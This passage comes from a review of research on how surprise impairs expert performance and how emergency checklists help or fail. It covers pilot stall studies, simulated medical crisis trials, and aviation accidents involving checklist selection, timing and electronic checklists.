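No pilot met more of the standards when surprised than when prepared. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although some of the increase must come from the sickness scale, which drew the pilots' eyes from the instruments. Every pilot recovered safely in both versions, losing only about 185 feet more height when surprised. The standards were also strict, and a pilot who lowered the nose and levelled the wings at the same moment failed the second one.

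Stress does not seem to explain the difference. The pilots reported only slightly more anxiety when surprised, which was not a statistically significant increase, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both versions. They also reported being more startled, so the test did not isolate surprise. But their surprise ratings rose much more, from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10, while their startle ratings rose from 1.2 to 4.3.

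### Reframing

Landman and colleagues explain the result with the idea of a frame, a set of connected knowledge that a person uses to interpret a situation. Experts rely on a frame to judge what to notice, what to expect and which procedures apply. When events don't fit the frame, the expert has to notice the mismatch, work out what could explain it, and switch to a frame that fits better. The right procedure comes readily to mind only after this switch, which is called reframing.

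When the captain at the burning apartment building saw flames on the fourth floor, he realized that the fire was not a small one in the laundry chute. The surprised pilots had to revise their understanding of the situation in a similar way within seconds. One explained afterwards that he had been picturing something else and needed to change his thinking. When the experimenters warned them about the stall, the pilots could do this in advance.

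Stress and haste both make reframing harder, because looking for a new explanation takes time as well as working memory and deliberate attention, which stress reduces. A frightened expert may settle on another wrong frame or be left with none. However, Chen and colleagues found that more surprised pilots did not respond more slowly to the digits after controlling for startle and event type. They suggest that their events were too easy to make sense of. A pilot whose display has gone black knows immediately what has happened and can look at the backup, so he or she has little reframing to do.

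### Are experts protected?

Experience offers some protection. In Chen and colleagues' study, pilots with more flying hours slowed down less when something went wrong (*r* = −0.60). Older pilots had also flown more, and age and flying hours were too closely related for the study to separate their effects. Since people generally react more slowly as they age, experience is the more plausible reason. But Monick and Zhang found no relationship between a physician's years of practice and the chance of identifying the blood clot.

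Surprise impaired performance even among experienced pilots. Those in Landman and colleagues' study had flown an average of almost 7,000 hours and had practised stall recovery shortly before the test. This suggests that protection comes from practising the specific thing an emergency makes difficult. Practising the steps of a procedure makes them easier to remember, but a pilot who always knows which emergency is coming gets no practice at recognizing it. Casner therefore recommends varying the drills and sometimes surprising pilots.

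That recommendation is sensible, but neither experiment tested it. Landman and colleagues also accept that thoroughly training pilots in the steps alone might have been enough. Their pilots met only 46 of the 80 standards even with a warning, so they had not fully mastered the procedure.

### What this means for aids

A checklist helps an expert who knows what is wrong but can't remember every step. It does much less for a pilot who mistakes a stall for an illusion of movement, because that pilot has no reason to look up the stall procedure. Worse, an expert who has misdiagnosed the problem may pick the wrong checklist and follow it carefully.

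Someone whose attention has narrowed needs a prompt to look elsewhere, such as a colleague reading out the airspeed and height. More alarms could make the narrowing worse, and so could a long checklist, since reading it takes attention from everything else.

To correct a mistaken understanding of a situation, experts need conflicting evidence that they can interpret quickly. A warning may not be enough. In Landman and colleagues' study, the surprised pilots departed from the procedure even though the simulator had a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when a stall is near. A command display showing "nose down" might have got them to act before they understood why, but a pilot without a clear understanding of the situation would be poorly placed to notice if the display's sensors were faulty.

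The right moment for an aid also depends on the problem. An aid that prompts an expert to reconsider the situation could help once the aircraft is under control but do harm a few seconds earlier. In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) found that pilots who had learned a mnemonic for calming down and observing made better decisions, but their immediate responses were worse.

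## Do emergency checklists help medical teams?

Cardiac arrests and massive bleeding during surgery are common in a large hospital but rare for any one doctor or nurse. Arriaga, Bader, Wong and colleagues (2013) tested whether checklists help in such emergencies. In their *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals handled 106 simulated crises. The teams missed 23 percent of the key steps when they worked from memory and 6 percent when they had checklists available.

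Gawande's *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery*, a report to the US agency that funded the trial, describes how teams of anaesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technologists spent a day in a simulated operating room. They handled a randomly chosen half of their scenarios with checklists and the rest from memory, so each team served as its own comparison. Copies of the checklists lay by the anaesthesia machine and in the nurses' work area. The crises included severe allergic reactions, air bubbles in the bloodstream, and malignant hyperthermia, which is dangerous overheating that some anaesthetic drugs can cause.

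The researchers drew 47 key steps from published guidelines. Three doctors watched the videos and marked each step as done or not done, and an outside doctor who didn't know the purpose of the trial also marked a 15 percent sample. Every team missed fewer steps with the checklists. The checklists helped both in cardiac arrests, for which hospital staff have standard training, and in rarer crises.

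### What the score measures

Checklists and scoring sheets in these trials come from much the same guidelines, so a team with a checklist has most of the marking scheme in front of it. Dryver, Forberg and colleagues (2021) scored teams in a similar way in *Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department*, and they admit that the method "may seem tautological". They argue that the result could still have been negative, because a checklist would have made no difference if staff already knew all the steps or if something other than memory was limiting their performance.

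That is a fair defence, and a later trial in primary care did come out negative. The score therefore measures whether a hurried team can read a list and act on it, but not whether the listed steps are right. In a simulation, the people who write the scenario decide in advance which treatments the patient needs. A team would get the mark for giving a recommended drug, even though a real patient may have other illnesses that make it useless or harmful.

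A few results depend less on the list. Reviewers in the emergency department trial counted 15 dangerous or inappropriate treatments, 14 of them in simulations without a checklist. *A simulation-based pilot study of crisis checklists in the emergency department* (2021) judged teams mainly on what happened to the simulated patient and whether the team named the diagnosis. Dryver, Olsson de Capretz and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, report that teams with checklists did better on both measures and completed 82 percent of critical steps, against 56 percent without. Even this evidence is only partly independent, because the people running the mannequin make it recover when they think the team has given the right treatment.

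### Trials in wards and emergency departments

Simulations elsewhere in the hospital have mostly favoured checklists too. According to the same 2023 paper, checklists in an intensive care trial raised the number of key items teams performed from 7 to 9. On a simulated surgical ward, an aid cut omissions of critical steps from 33 to 10 percent.

Dryver, Forberg and colleagues found the largest effect. In their trial, 41 resuscitation teams at four Swedish emergency departments treated a mannequin during their normal shifts, in their own rooms and with their own equipment. The simulations covered eight crises, including septic shock, prolonged seizures and two kinds of poisoning. Within 15 minutes, the typical team carried out 39 percent of the necessary treatments without a checklist and 86 percent with one.

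The researchers had chosen crises in which the usual first treatment fails. Doctors ordered appropriate first treatments in all but 3 of the 76 simulations, with or without a checklist. But after about ten minutes, the teams without checklists did almost nothing new, while the teams with checklists kept adding treatments. Twelve of the 38 simulations without checklists ended because the team had run out of ideas, compared with four of the 38 with checklists.

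The checklists also listed each drug's dose, how to give it and where that department kept it. These details probably helped, because teams in 26 of the simulations without checklists consulted pocketbooks, websites or other familiar aids and still did much worse.

In *Do cognitive aids reduce error rates in resuscitation team performance?*, Hall, Robertson and colleagues (2020) report an Australian trial called TEMPIST. Twenty-one groups of doctors and nurses managed 84 simulated emergencies, about half of them with a new handbook. The groups without it could still read the standard printed guidelines and look things up on computers and phones. The handbook had the same medical content as those guidelines, rearranged into single steps for someone to read aloud. Teams made errors on 38.9 percent of key tasks without the handbook and 18.8 percent with it. Since the medical content was the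 same, most of the benefit probably came from how it was arranged.

TEMPIST also counted wrong drugs, wrong settings and steps in the wrong order as errors, so its scoring was somewhat stricter than a count of omissions. However, an investigator who knew the purpose of the trial scored every recording.

### Trials with weaker results

*Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, the German trial that found a 9-point reduction in missed steps, tested less experienced doctors. Most were in their second or third year of practice and attending their first intensive care course. Half the teams received a folder of ten aids just before they started. They never used it in 41 of their 120 simulations, and in five they chose the wrong aid, which the researchers scored as zero. Teams that used the folder as intended missed 43 percent of the steps, compared with 60 percent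 for teams without it.

*The effect of an electronic cognitive aid* (St.Pierre, Luetcke and colleagues, 2017), another German trial, simulated a heart attack during a caesarean section. The patient needed a cardiac catheterization laboratory, where specialists can reopen a blocked artery. Teams with an electronic checklist completed 93 percent of the steps in the guidelines, compared with 69 percent for teams without it. But they did not call the laboratory any sooner, taking an average of 340 seconds after the diagnosis, compared with 295 seconds for the other teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All eight checklist teams knew the laboratory's phone number and none of the ten others did, so finding the number evidently did not cause the delay.

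The 93 percent also leaves out two of the ten checklist teams, which misdiagnosed the emergency as amniotic fluid embolism and carried out none of the critical steps for a heart attack. Counting them as having missed every step lowers the checklist group's score to 74 percent, only 5 points above the control group's. St.Pierre and colleagues had planned this exclusion because they wanted to study treatment after a correct diagnosis, so the 93 percent applies only to teams that have made one. The checklist probably didn't cause the misdiagnoses, because the researchers told teams to open it only once they had a diagnosis.

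Drew, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of a Pre-Arrival CPR Checklist on Resuscitation Quality*, tested a short list of targets for chest compressions and breathing support. Each trainee emergency doctor led a team of actors whose technique gradually got worse. With the list, patients went without good compressions for 29 percent of the cardiac arrest, compared with 42 percent without it (*p* = 0.07). The pandemic stopped the trial after 35 of the planned 53 doctors, so the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit. Seven of the 13 doctors with the list corrected an actor who was ventilating the patient too fast, compared with one of the 22 without it.

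The clearest null result comes from Swedish primary care. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* (Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues, 2021) describes 100 simulations at 22 health centres. In one scenario, the patient was unconscious from low blood sugar. In the other, a severe reaction to a wasp sting led to cardiac arrest. Each scenario called for five basic treatments. Teams left out at least one treatment in 16 of 45 simulations with checklists (36 percent) and 21 of 55 without them (38 percent).

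Teams with checklists gave enough sugar, or a drug that raises blood sugar, about two minutes earlier than teams without them. This was the only significant difference among ten comparisons of timing, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. If the checklists had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant difference.

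Unfamiliar equipment was the main obstacle for these teams. Of the 37 teams that tried an adrenaline injector, 28 used it incorrectly, including seven that held it upside down. Others couldn't find the concentrated glucose or connect the oxygen. A checklist with the line "give adrenaline" is little help to someone who doesn't know how to use the injector. Pictures might have helped, but practice with the equipment seems a more direct remedy.

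Even so, 90 percent of the staff who had the checklists agreed they would use them in a similar real case, compared with 94 percent in the emergency department trial, where checklists more than doubled the treatments performed. Staff approval is therefore not a reliable sign that a checklist works.

### Who reads the list, and when

A checklist helps only if somebody remembers it, opens it and keeps reading. In the trial by Arriaga and colleagues, some participants started using the checklist but put it down mid-crisis. Afterwards they asked who should read it, how many copies a room needs, and whether to open it at the first sign of trouble or only when the team is stuck.

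Dryver, Olsson de Capretz and colleagues describe a simulation in which teams with access to a checklist did not always use it systematically. In that simulation, teams performed every critical action only when one member had the job of reading the steps aloud. Someone with that job has a reason to keep reading when the patient gets worse, while the leader can watch the patient and decide whether each step makes sense. Without a reader, the leader must do both while stress narrows their attention.

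The trials delivered checklists in very different ways:

| Trial | What the team received | Steps missed without it | Steps missed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriaga and colleagues | Copies at two workstations | 23% | 6% |
| Dryver, Forberg and colleagues | The correct list on a large screen, run by a nurse or medical secretary | 61% | 14% |
| Hall and colleagues | A handbook for reading aloud | 39% | 19% |
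| St.Pierre and colleagues | A list on the anaesthesia computer, after training | 31% | 7% |
| *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids* | A folder, handed over just before the emergency | 60% | 51% |

The difference between the second and last rows fits the idea that having a reader matters, as does the failure of the posters in primary care. But these trials also differed in their staff, their emergencies and how they scored errors, so the table can't isolate the reader's effect. In the emergency department trial, an investigator also put the right checklist on the screen. In a real emergency, the team would have to choose the checklist themselves, and cockpit crews also make mistakes at this step.

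Clinicians don't necessarily see the need for a reader. Only 7 of the 25 participants St.Pierre and colleagues surveyed thought one would be required to introduce the checklist successfully.

When to open the list depends on how the team plans to use it. In read-do use, someone reads a step and then the team carries it out. In do-confirm use, the team acts first, then reads the list to check for missed steps. A team can also consult the list for a single fact, such as a dose. Dryver, Olsson de Capretz and colleagues call this sampling.

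Do-confirm suits experts who decide by recognition, because they can take the familiar first steps before consulting the checklist. The emergency department results suggest that this approach is often right, since doctors there already knew the first treatments but needed help with the later ones. Read-do makes more sense when nobody on the team has treated the condition before or when the order of steps is critical. No trial described here compared the two directly.

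### Speed, workload and teamwork

The main fear about checklists is that reading them delays treatment. In the emergency department trial, checklists did not slow the first treatments, and in the caesarean trial they neither sped up nor significantly delayed the most urgent call. These results are reassuring, but both trials tested emergencies in which there was time for a minute or two of reading.

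Checklists seem to help less in a cardiac arrest, which leaves less time, than in other emergencies. In TEMPIST, the handbook reduced errors by 13 percentage points in a cardiac arrest and by 21 to 24 points in the other three emergencies. In the German trial of junior doctors, teams that used the right aid missed a smaller share of steps than teams without one. The difference was 13 points in a cardiac arrest after a heart attack, 19 points in one caused by high potassium, and 24 points when the patient had a dangerously fast heart rhythm but no cardiac arrest. The difference between emergencies in TEMPIST was not statistically significant, and the German figures leave out teams that ignored the folder. Staff made plenty of errors in cardiac arrests without help, so the smaller gain is not simply because they already knew what to do.

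One explanation is that resuscitation depends heavily on timing. Teams must check the heart rhythm every two minutes, change the person doing compressions and repeat adrenaline at intervals, all while working on the patient. In *The use of a cognitive aid app supports guideline-conforming cardiopulmonary resuscitations*, Grundgeiger, Hahn and colleagues (2021) designed an aid for well-trained hospital teams and found that the teams needed help with timing more than a list of steps. The researchers therefore built a tablet app with timers that change colour when the next action is due.

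They tested the app with 63 pairs of one emergency doctor and one nurse. On a scale from 0 to 2, pairs with the app scored 1.47 for resuscitation quality, and pairs without it scored 1.24. Rhythm checks ran an average of 12 seconds late with the app and 31 seconds late without it. Doctors and nurses both found the task less mentally demanding with the app, although they felt just as hurried. However, nurses with the app rated their performance as less successful than nurses without it did. The comparison leaves out two teams that misread the heart rhythm. Both had the app, but it offered no help with reading the rhythm, so it probably didn't cause the errors.

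*Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system* also found a lower workload for team leaders, in 18 simulated cardiac arrests in children. The comparison group used a standard pocket card, so the trial compared two forms of aid. The review by Mommers and colleagues cites evidence that aids can raise or lower workload and make teams more or less efficient. Only 10 of the 58 aids it covered were designed for a whole team, which may explain some of the variation, since an aid that reduces the leader's workload may pass the work to a nurse.

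There is less evidence about teamwork. In the trial by Drew and colleagues, doctors who had the list of compression targets commented on those targets a median of 6 times, compared with 2.5 for doctors without it. Saying a target aloud gives colleagues a chance to correct themselves. But the colleagues were actors, so the trial couldn't measure how a real team would have responded.

*Cognitive aids used in simulated resuscitation*, a systematic review, suggests that health professionals should use aids during resuscitation, though it rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to combine their results. The review does not suggest aids for untrained bystanders, for whom some studies reported undesirable effects. Unlike professionals, who need only a reminder, bystanders have to learn what each instruction means while the patient waits.

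### Do experienced staff benefit?

In the emergency department trial, the benefit did not depend on the experience of the senior doctor or nurse, but this is weak evidence about experts because 25 of the 31 doctors were still in training. The pairs who used the resuscitation app provide better evidence. Their doctors all had a qualification in emergency medicine, and the median experience in each group was between five and eight years. These pairs still performed better with the app, so training for an emergency does not make every aid redundant.

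St.Pierre and colleagues conclude that trainees gained more from the checklist than consultants and nurses did. Six of nine trainees said it had reminded them of steps they might have forgotten, compared with two of eight consultants. Trainees and consultants worked in the same teams, so the evidence for this difference is largely self-reported, and consultants may be less willing to admit forgetting something.

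In primary care, most of the staff had worked for more than ten years, and the checklists hardly helped them. But their experience was mainly with ordinary consultations, and probably few had much practice with an adrenaline injector. None of these trials grouped participants by how often they had treated the emergency being tested.

### Evidence from real emergencies

The best available evidence from real crises comes from interviews. Dryver, Olsson de Capretz and colleagues summarize a study of anaesthetists who had dealt with emergencies in 69 patients. When teams used an emergency manual, a collection of crisis checklists, it led them to find and correct an omission in 59 percent of cases. When teams did not use one, the anaesthetists identified omissions or delays in 56 percent. The anaesthetists giving these accounts may already have believed in the manual, and teams probably used it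 in different kinds of emergency from those they handled without it.

Almoite-Eeles and Foran report in *Barriers to and facilitators of using cognitive aids in perioperative emergencies* that use of cognitive aids, such as emergency manuals, remains low even where they are available.

The 2023 paper is a protocol for testing a digital manual on real patients in the emergency department in Lund, Sweden. After the team settles on a treatment plan, a nurse asks which checklist to display, reads it aloud and records what the team adds because of it. The doctor in charge may stop the reading at any time. Three specialists then judge the treatments in 50 cases as necessary, neutral or unnecessary, without knowing which ones the checklist prompted.

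This design avoids much of the scoring problem, since a needless scan counts against the checklist even if the checklist includes it. But the standard for success is low. Under the protocol, the result is clinically meaningful if 10 percent of additions are necessary, so a checklist could meet the standard even if the other nine out of ten were neutral or unnecessary. The study also has no randomized comparison group, and its designers say it can't establish an effect on survival.

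*Impact of Checklist Implementation on Endotracheal Intubation‐Related Complications in Critically Ill Adults*, another Swedish study, compared complications in intensive care patients before and after a unit introduced a checklist for inserting a breathing tube. With the checklist, staff more often supplied oxygen during the procedure, as it recommended, but the study did not show a reduction in immediate complications such as low oxygen or low blood pressure. A before-and-after comparison can miss a benefit if patients or staff changed in the meantime.

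Routine surgical checklists have a much longer record with real patients. The World Health Organization introduced one in 2009 for teams to use before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Gawande, who led the work on crisis checklists, reports that it reduced complications and deaths, and the Lund researchers call the international evidence for this robust. But in a 2014 study, Urbach and colleagues compared results at hospitals across Ontario before and after the hospitals adopted surgical checklists, and found no significant reduction in complications or deaths.

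A routine checklist is easier to use than a crisis checklist in one respect, because the team knows exactly when to use it. If hospitals can adopt even routine checklists without a detectable benefit, then supplying a crisis manual that staff must remember to open in the middle of a haemorrhage will not be enough. At Lund, the researchers assigned a particular nurse to open the manual and planned to train everyone who worked in the room before it came into use.

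## Why do emergency checklists in the cockpit sometimes fail?

Unlike the teams in the Swedish emergency department trial, pilots have to find the right checklist themselves, in a handbook that may contain almost 400, while flying the aircraft. Most emergencies in the air end well, so the failures described here are exceptions, but investigators have documented many of them in detail.

Burian's NASA analysis examined 11 sets of airline checklists for five types of airliner. She looked mainly at whether pilots could find the right list and then follow the right steps within it. She did not watch pilots use the lists, so her analysis can show where a list makes mistakes likely but not how often pilots make them. Some of the evidence about pilots comes from her earlier paper, *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, which drew on interviews with more than 50 crew members who had been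 through emergencies or accidents, and on observations of about as many pilots in simulator training.

### Choosing the wrong list

A warning message often names a symptom. When an engine stops, for example, its oil pressure falls, and the crew may see a low oil pressure message. The earlier paper reports that crews in simulators often used the low oil pressure checklist when they needed the one for engine failure.

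In *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* (2005), Au studied this kind of mistake. He sat Boeing 737 pilots in front of a poster of the cockpit, described the symptoms of five failures and asked what they would do. They had their airline's handbook with them. Pilots usually revise before a test, so he told them he was studying the aircraft's warning system. He excluded one of the 16 pilots for guessing the study's real purpose.

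In one scenario, an engine showed no oil pressure while the pilots were starting it on the ground. Four of the 15 chose the low oil pressure checklist instead of the one for abandoning the start. Two of the four realized their mistake as they read on, because steps such as preparing for a single-engine landing made no sense on the ground. In another, an engine was banging and running too hot. Only two pilots reached the right checklist, one of them after Au had said that the engine was "surging", a word that suggested the checklist's title.

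In total, the pilots made 23 selection errors in 75 scenarios, and Au attributes 20 to fixation on a single cue. The error rate was probably higher than usual because he chose failures that have no warning light of their own. The pilots also heard the symptoms described and couldn't look at the instruments. On the other hand, they were under no stress and didn't have to fly.

The two pilots who corrected themselves did so because the checklist's steps didn't fit their situation. Designers can make such a mismatch easier to notice by stating at the top of each checklist when it applies and which other symptoms to look for. They can also write a checklist for a symptom rather than a cause. Only two of the 11 handbooks in the NASA analysis had a checklist for an aircraft that turns or rolls without the pilot commanding it. With the other nine, pilots had to work out the cause before they could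 choose a checklist. Burian suggests starting with general recovery steps and only then dividing the checklist by cause.

A crew that diagnoses the problem correctly may still not find the right checklist. In 1980, the crew of Saudi Arabian Airlines flight 163 spent several minutes searching for the cargo fire checklist. They looked in the "Abnormal" section of the handbook, but it was in the "Emergency" section. The aircraft landed, but all 301 people on board died before anyone got out, so the trouble finding the checklist was only part of what went wrong. Some airlines now list the same checklist under several titles, which is easy to do and helps pilots who can't recall the exact wording.

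### Running out of time

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of birds about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. The Airbus A320 was below 3,000 feet, and both engines lost almost all thrust. The crew had about 210 seconds before they landed on the Hudson River. The official US accident report, NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), gives the time of the bird strike as about 15:27, and Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-214 N106US, Thursday 15 January 2009* gives the time of the landing as 15:31.

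The captain took control and, five seconds later, called for the dual-engine failure checklist. *A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009*, an account that quotes the official report, describes it as three pages long, in three parts. The crew completed most of the first part, which dealt mainly with restarting the engines, and ran out of time before reaching the other two. If the three parts were equally long, the whole checklist would have taken more than nine minutes at that pace.

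The crew used the time well. The NTSB found that they started the checklist, made radio calls, chose where to land, set up the aircraft for landing on water and warned the cabin. The captain also started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. This kept the flight computers in a mode that protects against a stall. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries.

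The NTSB concluded that the crew would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for a failure at low altitude. Finishing it might not have improved the outcome much, since the report also concluded that landing on the river gave the best chance of survival. A crew that made worse choices might have suffered more from not reaching the later pages.

In 2010 the NTSB recommended that regulators require manufacturers to write a low-altitude checklist and airlines to use it. But of the 11 checklists for the failure of both engines that the 2014 NASA analysis covered, none had an early exit for crews close to the ground. Four ended on the assumption that at least one engine had restarted.

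Burian calls such exits opt-out gates. An example would be a line near the top reading "If landing is imminent, go to the ditching steps." A pilot may correctly stay on the list at the gate but be too busy to think of leaving two minutes later, so it is better to repeat the gate in long lists. The need is greatest in a fire. In 1998, Swissair flight 111 crashed about 20 minutes after its crew first noticed a strange smell, but the smoke and fire checklists they were using could have taken 30 minutes or more.

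Sometimes a crew can't use a written checklist. In 1988, Aloha Airlines flight 243 lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. In the 13 minutes before landing, its crew completed all or much of 17 checklists, largely from memory, and opened the handbook once, to look up a landing speed.

### Failures without an alert

Between 13 and 36 percent of the checklists in each handbook covered conditions that the aircraft can't detect directly, so the crew has to recognize the problem and remember that a checklist for it exists.

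Unreliable airspeed is the best-known example. An airliner measures its speed with pitot tubes, which face forward and register the pressure of the oncoming air. If something blocks a tube, the computers detect only the consequences, such as conflicting readings. They may disconnect the autopilot and give simultaneous warnings that the aircraft is flying too fast and that it is about to stall, which usually means it is flying too slowly.

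In 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and everyone on board died. Investigators reconstructed the messages the crew would have seen if they had cleared none. The first mention of an airspeed disagreement would have appeared more than two minutes into an emergency that lasted less than four. Meanwhile, the guidance bars on the pilots' main displays repeatedly vanished and came back, sometimes within seconds. Everyone also died in the 1996 crash of Birgenair flight 301, in which a pitot tube was blocked, probably by mud or insect debris. The first messages on that flight were "RUDDER RATIO" and "MACH/SPD TRIM", neither of which would lead most people to suspect a blocked tube.

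Nine of the 11 handbooks had a checklist for unreliable airspeed, but a crew that followed the alerts would seldom have found it. Burian identified 19 checklists tied to alerts that a blocked tube might set off. By a count from her data, only three mentioned the airspeed checklist in any airline's version. Some omissions may have been deliberate, because the airspeed checklist isn't always the right one to use. But none of the 19 included a warning against using it, so crews had to decide for themselves whether it applied.

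A checklist could have helped the Air France crew only early on, because once an aircraft has stalled, pilots must recognize the stall and recover in less time than it takes to read a checklist.

The crew of Air Transat flight 236 had more time. Over the Atlantic in 2001, they noticed odd oil readings in the right engine, and about half an hour later they received a message that the fuel tanks were imbalanced. They carried out the imbalance procedure from memory. The printed version began with a warning not to use it if there might be a fuel leak. There was a leak, and the crew fed more fuel to it by opening a connection between the tanks. They thought the low fuel readings were a computer error until after the right engine had stopped, and they later glided to a landing in the Azores.

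Reading the checklist might not have saved the fuel. Investigators thought that even if the crew had read the warning, they might have had no reason to suspect a leak, because the oil readings seemed unrelated to fuel. The condition "if you suspect a leak" gave them no way to detect one. A better checklist would have included a way, such as comparing the fuel remaining with the amount the engines should have burned.

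Some failures have no checklist. None of the 11 handbooks covered the loss of all hydraulic systems, which pilots need to move the control surfaces. Designers had probably judged this loss "extremely improbable", meaning a chance of about one in a billion or less per hour of flight, but it happened to United Airlines flight 232 in 1989. Including a checklist for every conceivable failure would make a handbook unusable, so crews will always need some ability to work without one.

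### Branches and jumps

One checklist often has to cover several versions of an emergency, so designers put conditions, such as "If in icing conditions", before steps that apply only in some cases. The pilot has to judge whether each condition is true, find the right steps and skip the others. Some conditions combine "and" with "or", which is hard to work out under stress. Others require the pilot to turn to another checklist or a table and then come back.

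Burian counted these jumps in the checklists for the failure of both engines. A crew that tried each restart method once without restarting either engine would have to make between one and eight jumps, with an average of five. Each jump takes attention away from flying, and the crew may end up on the wrong line.

But removing the jumps can make a checklist worse. The two checklists with no internal jumps were easier to follow because they covered fewer situations, and both were among the four with no guidance for a crew that couldn't restart either engine. A better solution, known as "get-in, stay-in", is to copy everything the crew will need until landing into a single checklist. Fewer than half of the 11 checklists did this to any degree. The copying makes a paper handbook longer, but the extra length matters less on a screen.

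Arithmetic causes similar trouble. After some failures, pilots have to multiply the normal landing distance by a number between 1.1 and 1.725. The earlier paper by Burian describes crews struggling with this in simulators and instructors telling them to "just double" the distance. Doubling is sensible because it always overestimates the distance needed, but it could lead a crew to reject a runway that was long enough.

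### Steps from memory

Airlines differ over which steps pilots should memorize even when they fly the same aircraft. Of three airlines flying the A320, one required 11 memory items for unreliable airspeed, another required one and the third required none. Burian found no research that could settle the matter.

Memory items are also harder than they look. About 12 percent of the 239 she classified were conditions, timings or notes rather than actions, so the pilot had to remember when to act as well as what to do. Another 24 required both pilots to agree that they had the right switch, which is easy to forget when surprised.

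In an engine-shutdown simulation, Mosier and colleagues compared electronic checklists with paper ones, and working from memory with working from a list. They concluded that memorized procedures, like the electronic checklists, make crews' responses more automatic and so discourage them from gathering information. A pilot who has practised a sequence many times can finish it without checking that it fits the situation.

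The pilots in Au's study at first seemed to behave differently, improvising rather than reciting a fixed sequence. When Au described a failure of both engines, they added steps such as advancing the thrust levers or waiting three seconds before a restart. Some went against the checklist's guidance and were willing to let the engines overheat, which could have turned a temporary loss of power into permanent damage. When he described a runaway stabilizer, in which part of the tail keeps moving and pushes the nose up or down, four of the 15 tried to counter it with the electric switches. One of them had done this successfully in a real emergency.

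These results conflict less than they seem to, because crews who act automatically and crews who improvise can both start moving switches before they have established what is wrong. Au had no comparison group working only from the checklist, so he can't show that relying on memory caused the extra steps. He also focused on added steps and did not report how often pilots left steps out.

A study of emergency descents at United Airlines, which Au summarizes, compared crews working from the checklist with crews working from memory. The checklist crews took longer to get through the steps but reached a safe altitude sooner. Crews working from memory sometimes forgot to deploy the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft lose height quickly. Reading the checklist can therefore save time overall if it keeps crews from missing an important enough step, though putting on the oxygen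 mask is still an exception.

As a compromise, many airlines now put the urgent steps from every checklist on a card, often printed on the cover of the handbook. Nine of the 11 sets had one. One airline cut its memory items from 70 to 30 when it introduced its card during the NASA study.

### Electronic checklists

An electronic checklist that is connected to the aircraft's sensors can prevent many of these mistakes. Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, lists 15 ways in which crews go wrong with paper and explains how the Boeing 777's system deals with 14 of them. These are some of the most important:

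| Mistake with a paper checklist | What the Boeing 777's system does |
|---|---|
| Opening the wrong list for an alert | Queues the list that matches the alert |
| Skipping a step | Marks the next unfinished step and withholds "checklist complete" until every step is done |
| Losing the place after an interruption | Returns to the same step |
| Moving the wrong switch | Leaves the step unticked, if sensors can detect the switch |
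| Following the wrong branch | Moves to the next step in the right branch |
| Forgetting a step that has to wait until landing | Adds it to the approach or landing checklist |

Boorman and a colleague at Boeing then estimated how many accidents such systems would have prevented. They chose 81 accidents from 1978 to 2001 for close analysis. For each, they estimated the probability that the crew had made a checklist error and the probability that, given such an error, an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident. They then multiplied the two. An accident with a 60 percent chance of a checklist error and a 50 percent chance of prevention would count as 0.3 of an accident prevented.

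By this method, the 777's system would have prevented 15.2 of the 81 accidents. A simpler version with no connection to sensors or alerts, like a checklist on a tablet, would have prevented 8.3. A more advanced version that also warned crews about unfinished checklists before take-off and landing would have prevented 19.5. Nearly half the benefit of the 777's system therefore seems to come from its connection to the aircraft.

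In Detroit in 1987, the crew of an MD-80 skipped the taxi checklist, which included setting the flaps. They went on to the next checklist and tried to take off with the flaps unset. The separate warning system also failed, and the crash killed 156 people. The 777's checklist system always displays the next checklist in order, so the crew would have seen the taxi checklist with the flaps still marked as unfinished.

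The estimates are probably too favourable. Boorman acknowledges that the two analysts were not unbiased, since both worked on Boeing's electronic checklist. The method also counts accidents the system would have prevented but not any it might have caused. Mosier and colleagues had already suggested that it could cause some if crews trust its ticks and stop looking at the instruments.

An electronic checklist also does little for a crew that has misunderstood the emergency. If the only alert is for a symptom, the system will bring up the checklist for that symptom, and may do so faster than the crew could have found it on paper. Manufacturers reduce this risk by suppressing some secondary alerts. For a failure without an alert, 777 pilots still have to choose the checklist from a menu, and A320 pilots have to go to a separate handbook. Airlines can't easily change what the screen shows, so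 two of the three A320 airlines in the NASA analysis also gave their pilots about ten paper checklists to use in place of the steps on the screen, which means those pilots have to check the paper before following the screen.

### Letting the aircraft carry out the steps

The next stage is a checklist that moves the switches itself. Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues built one for *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* (2021). The pilot starts it by pressing a button and can stop it at any time. It carries out steps that sensors can confirm, handles waiting periods and does landing calculations. It leaves the pilot any irreversible actions and any steps that both pilots must agree on. These stay on the screen, while the automated steps disappear from the pilot's short version of the list.

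Twelve airline pilots each dealt with an electrical and a hydraulic failure in a simulated cockpit. Half used the automated checklist and half a copy of the Boeing 787's electronic checklist.

| Median result | Boeing 787 checklist | Automated checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on checklists, electrical failure | 729 seconds | 501 seconds |
| Time spent on checklists, hydraulic failure | 322 seconds | 187 seconds |
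| Time to choose an airport, electrical failure | 475 seconds | 233 seconds |
| Time to choose an airport, hydraulic failure | 329 seconds | 158 seconds |

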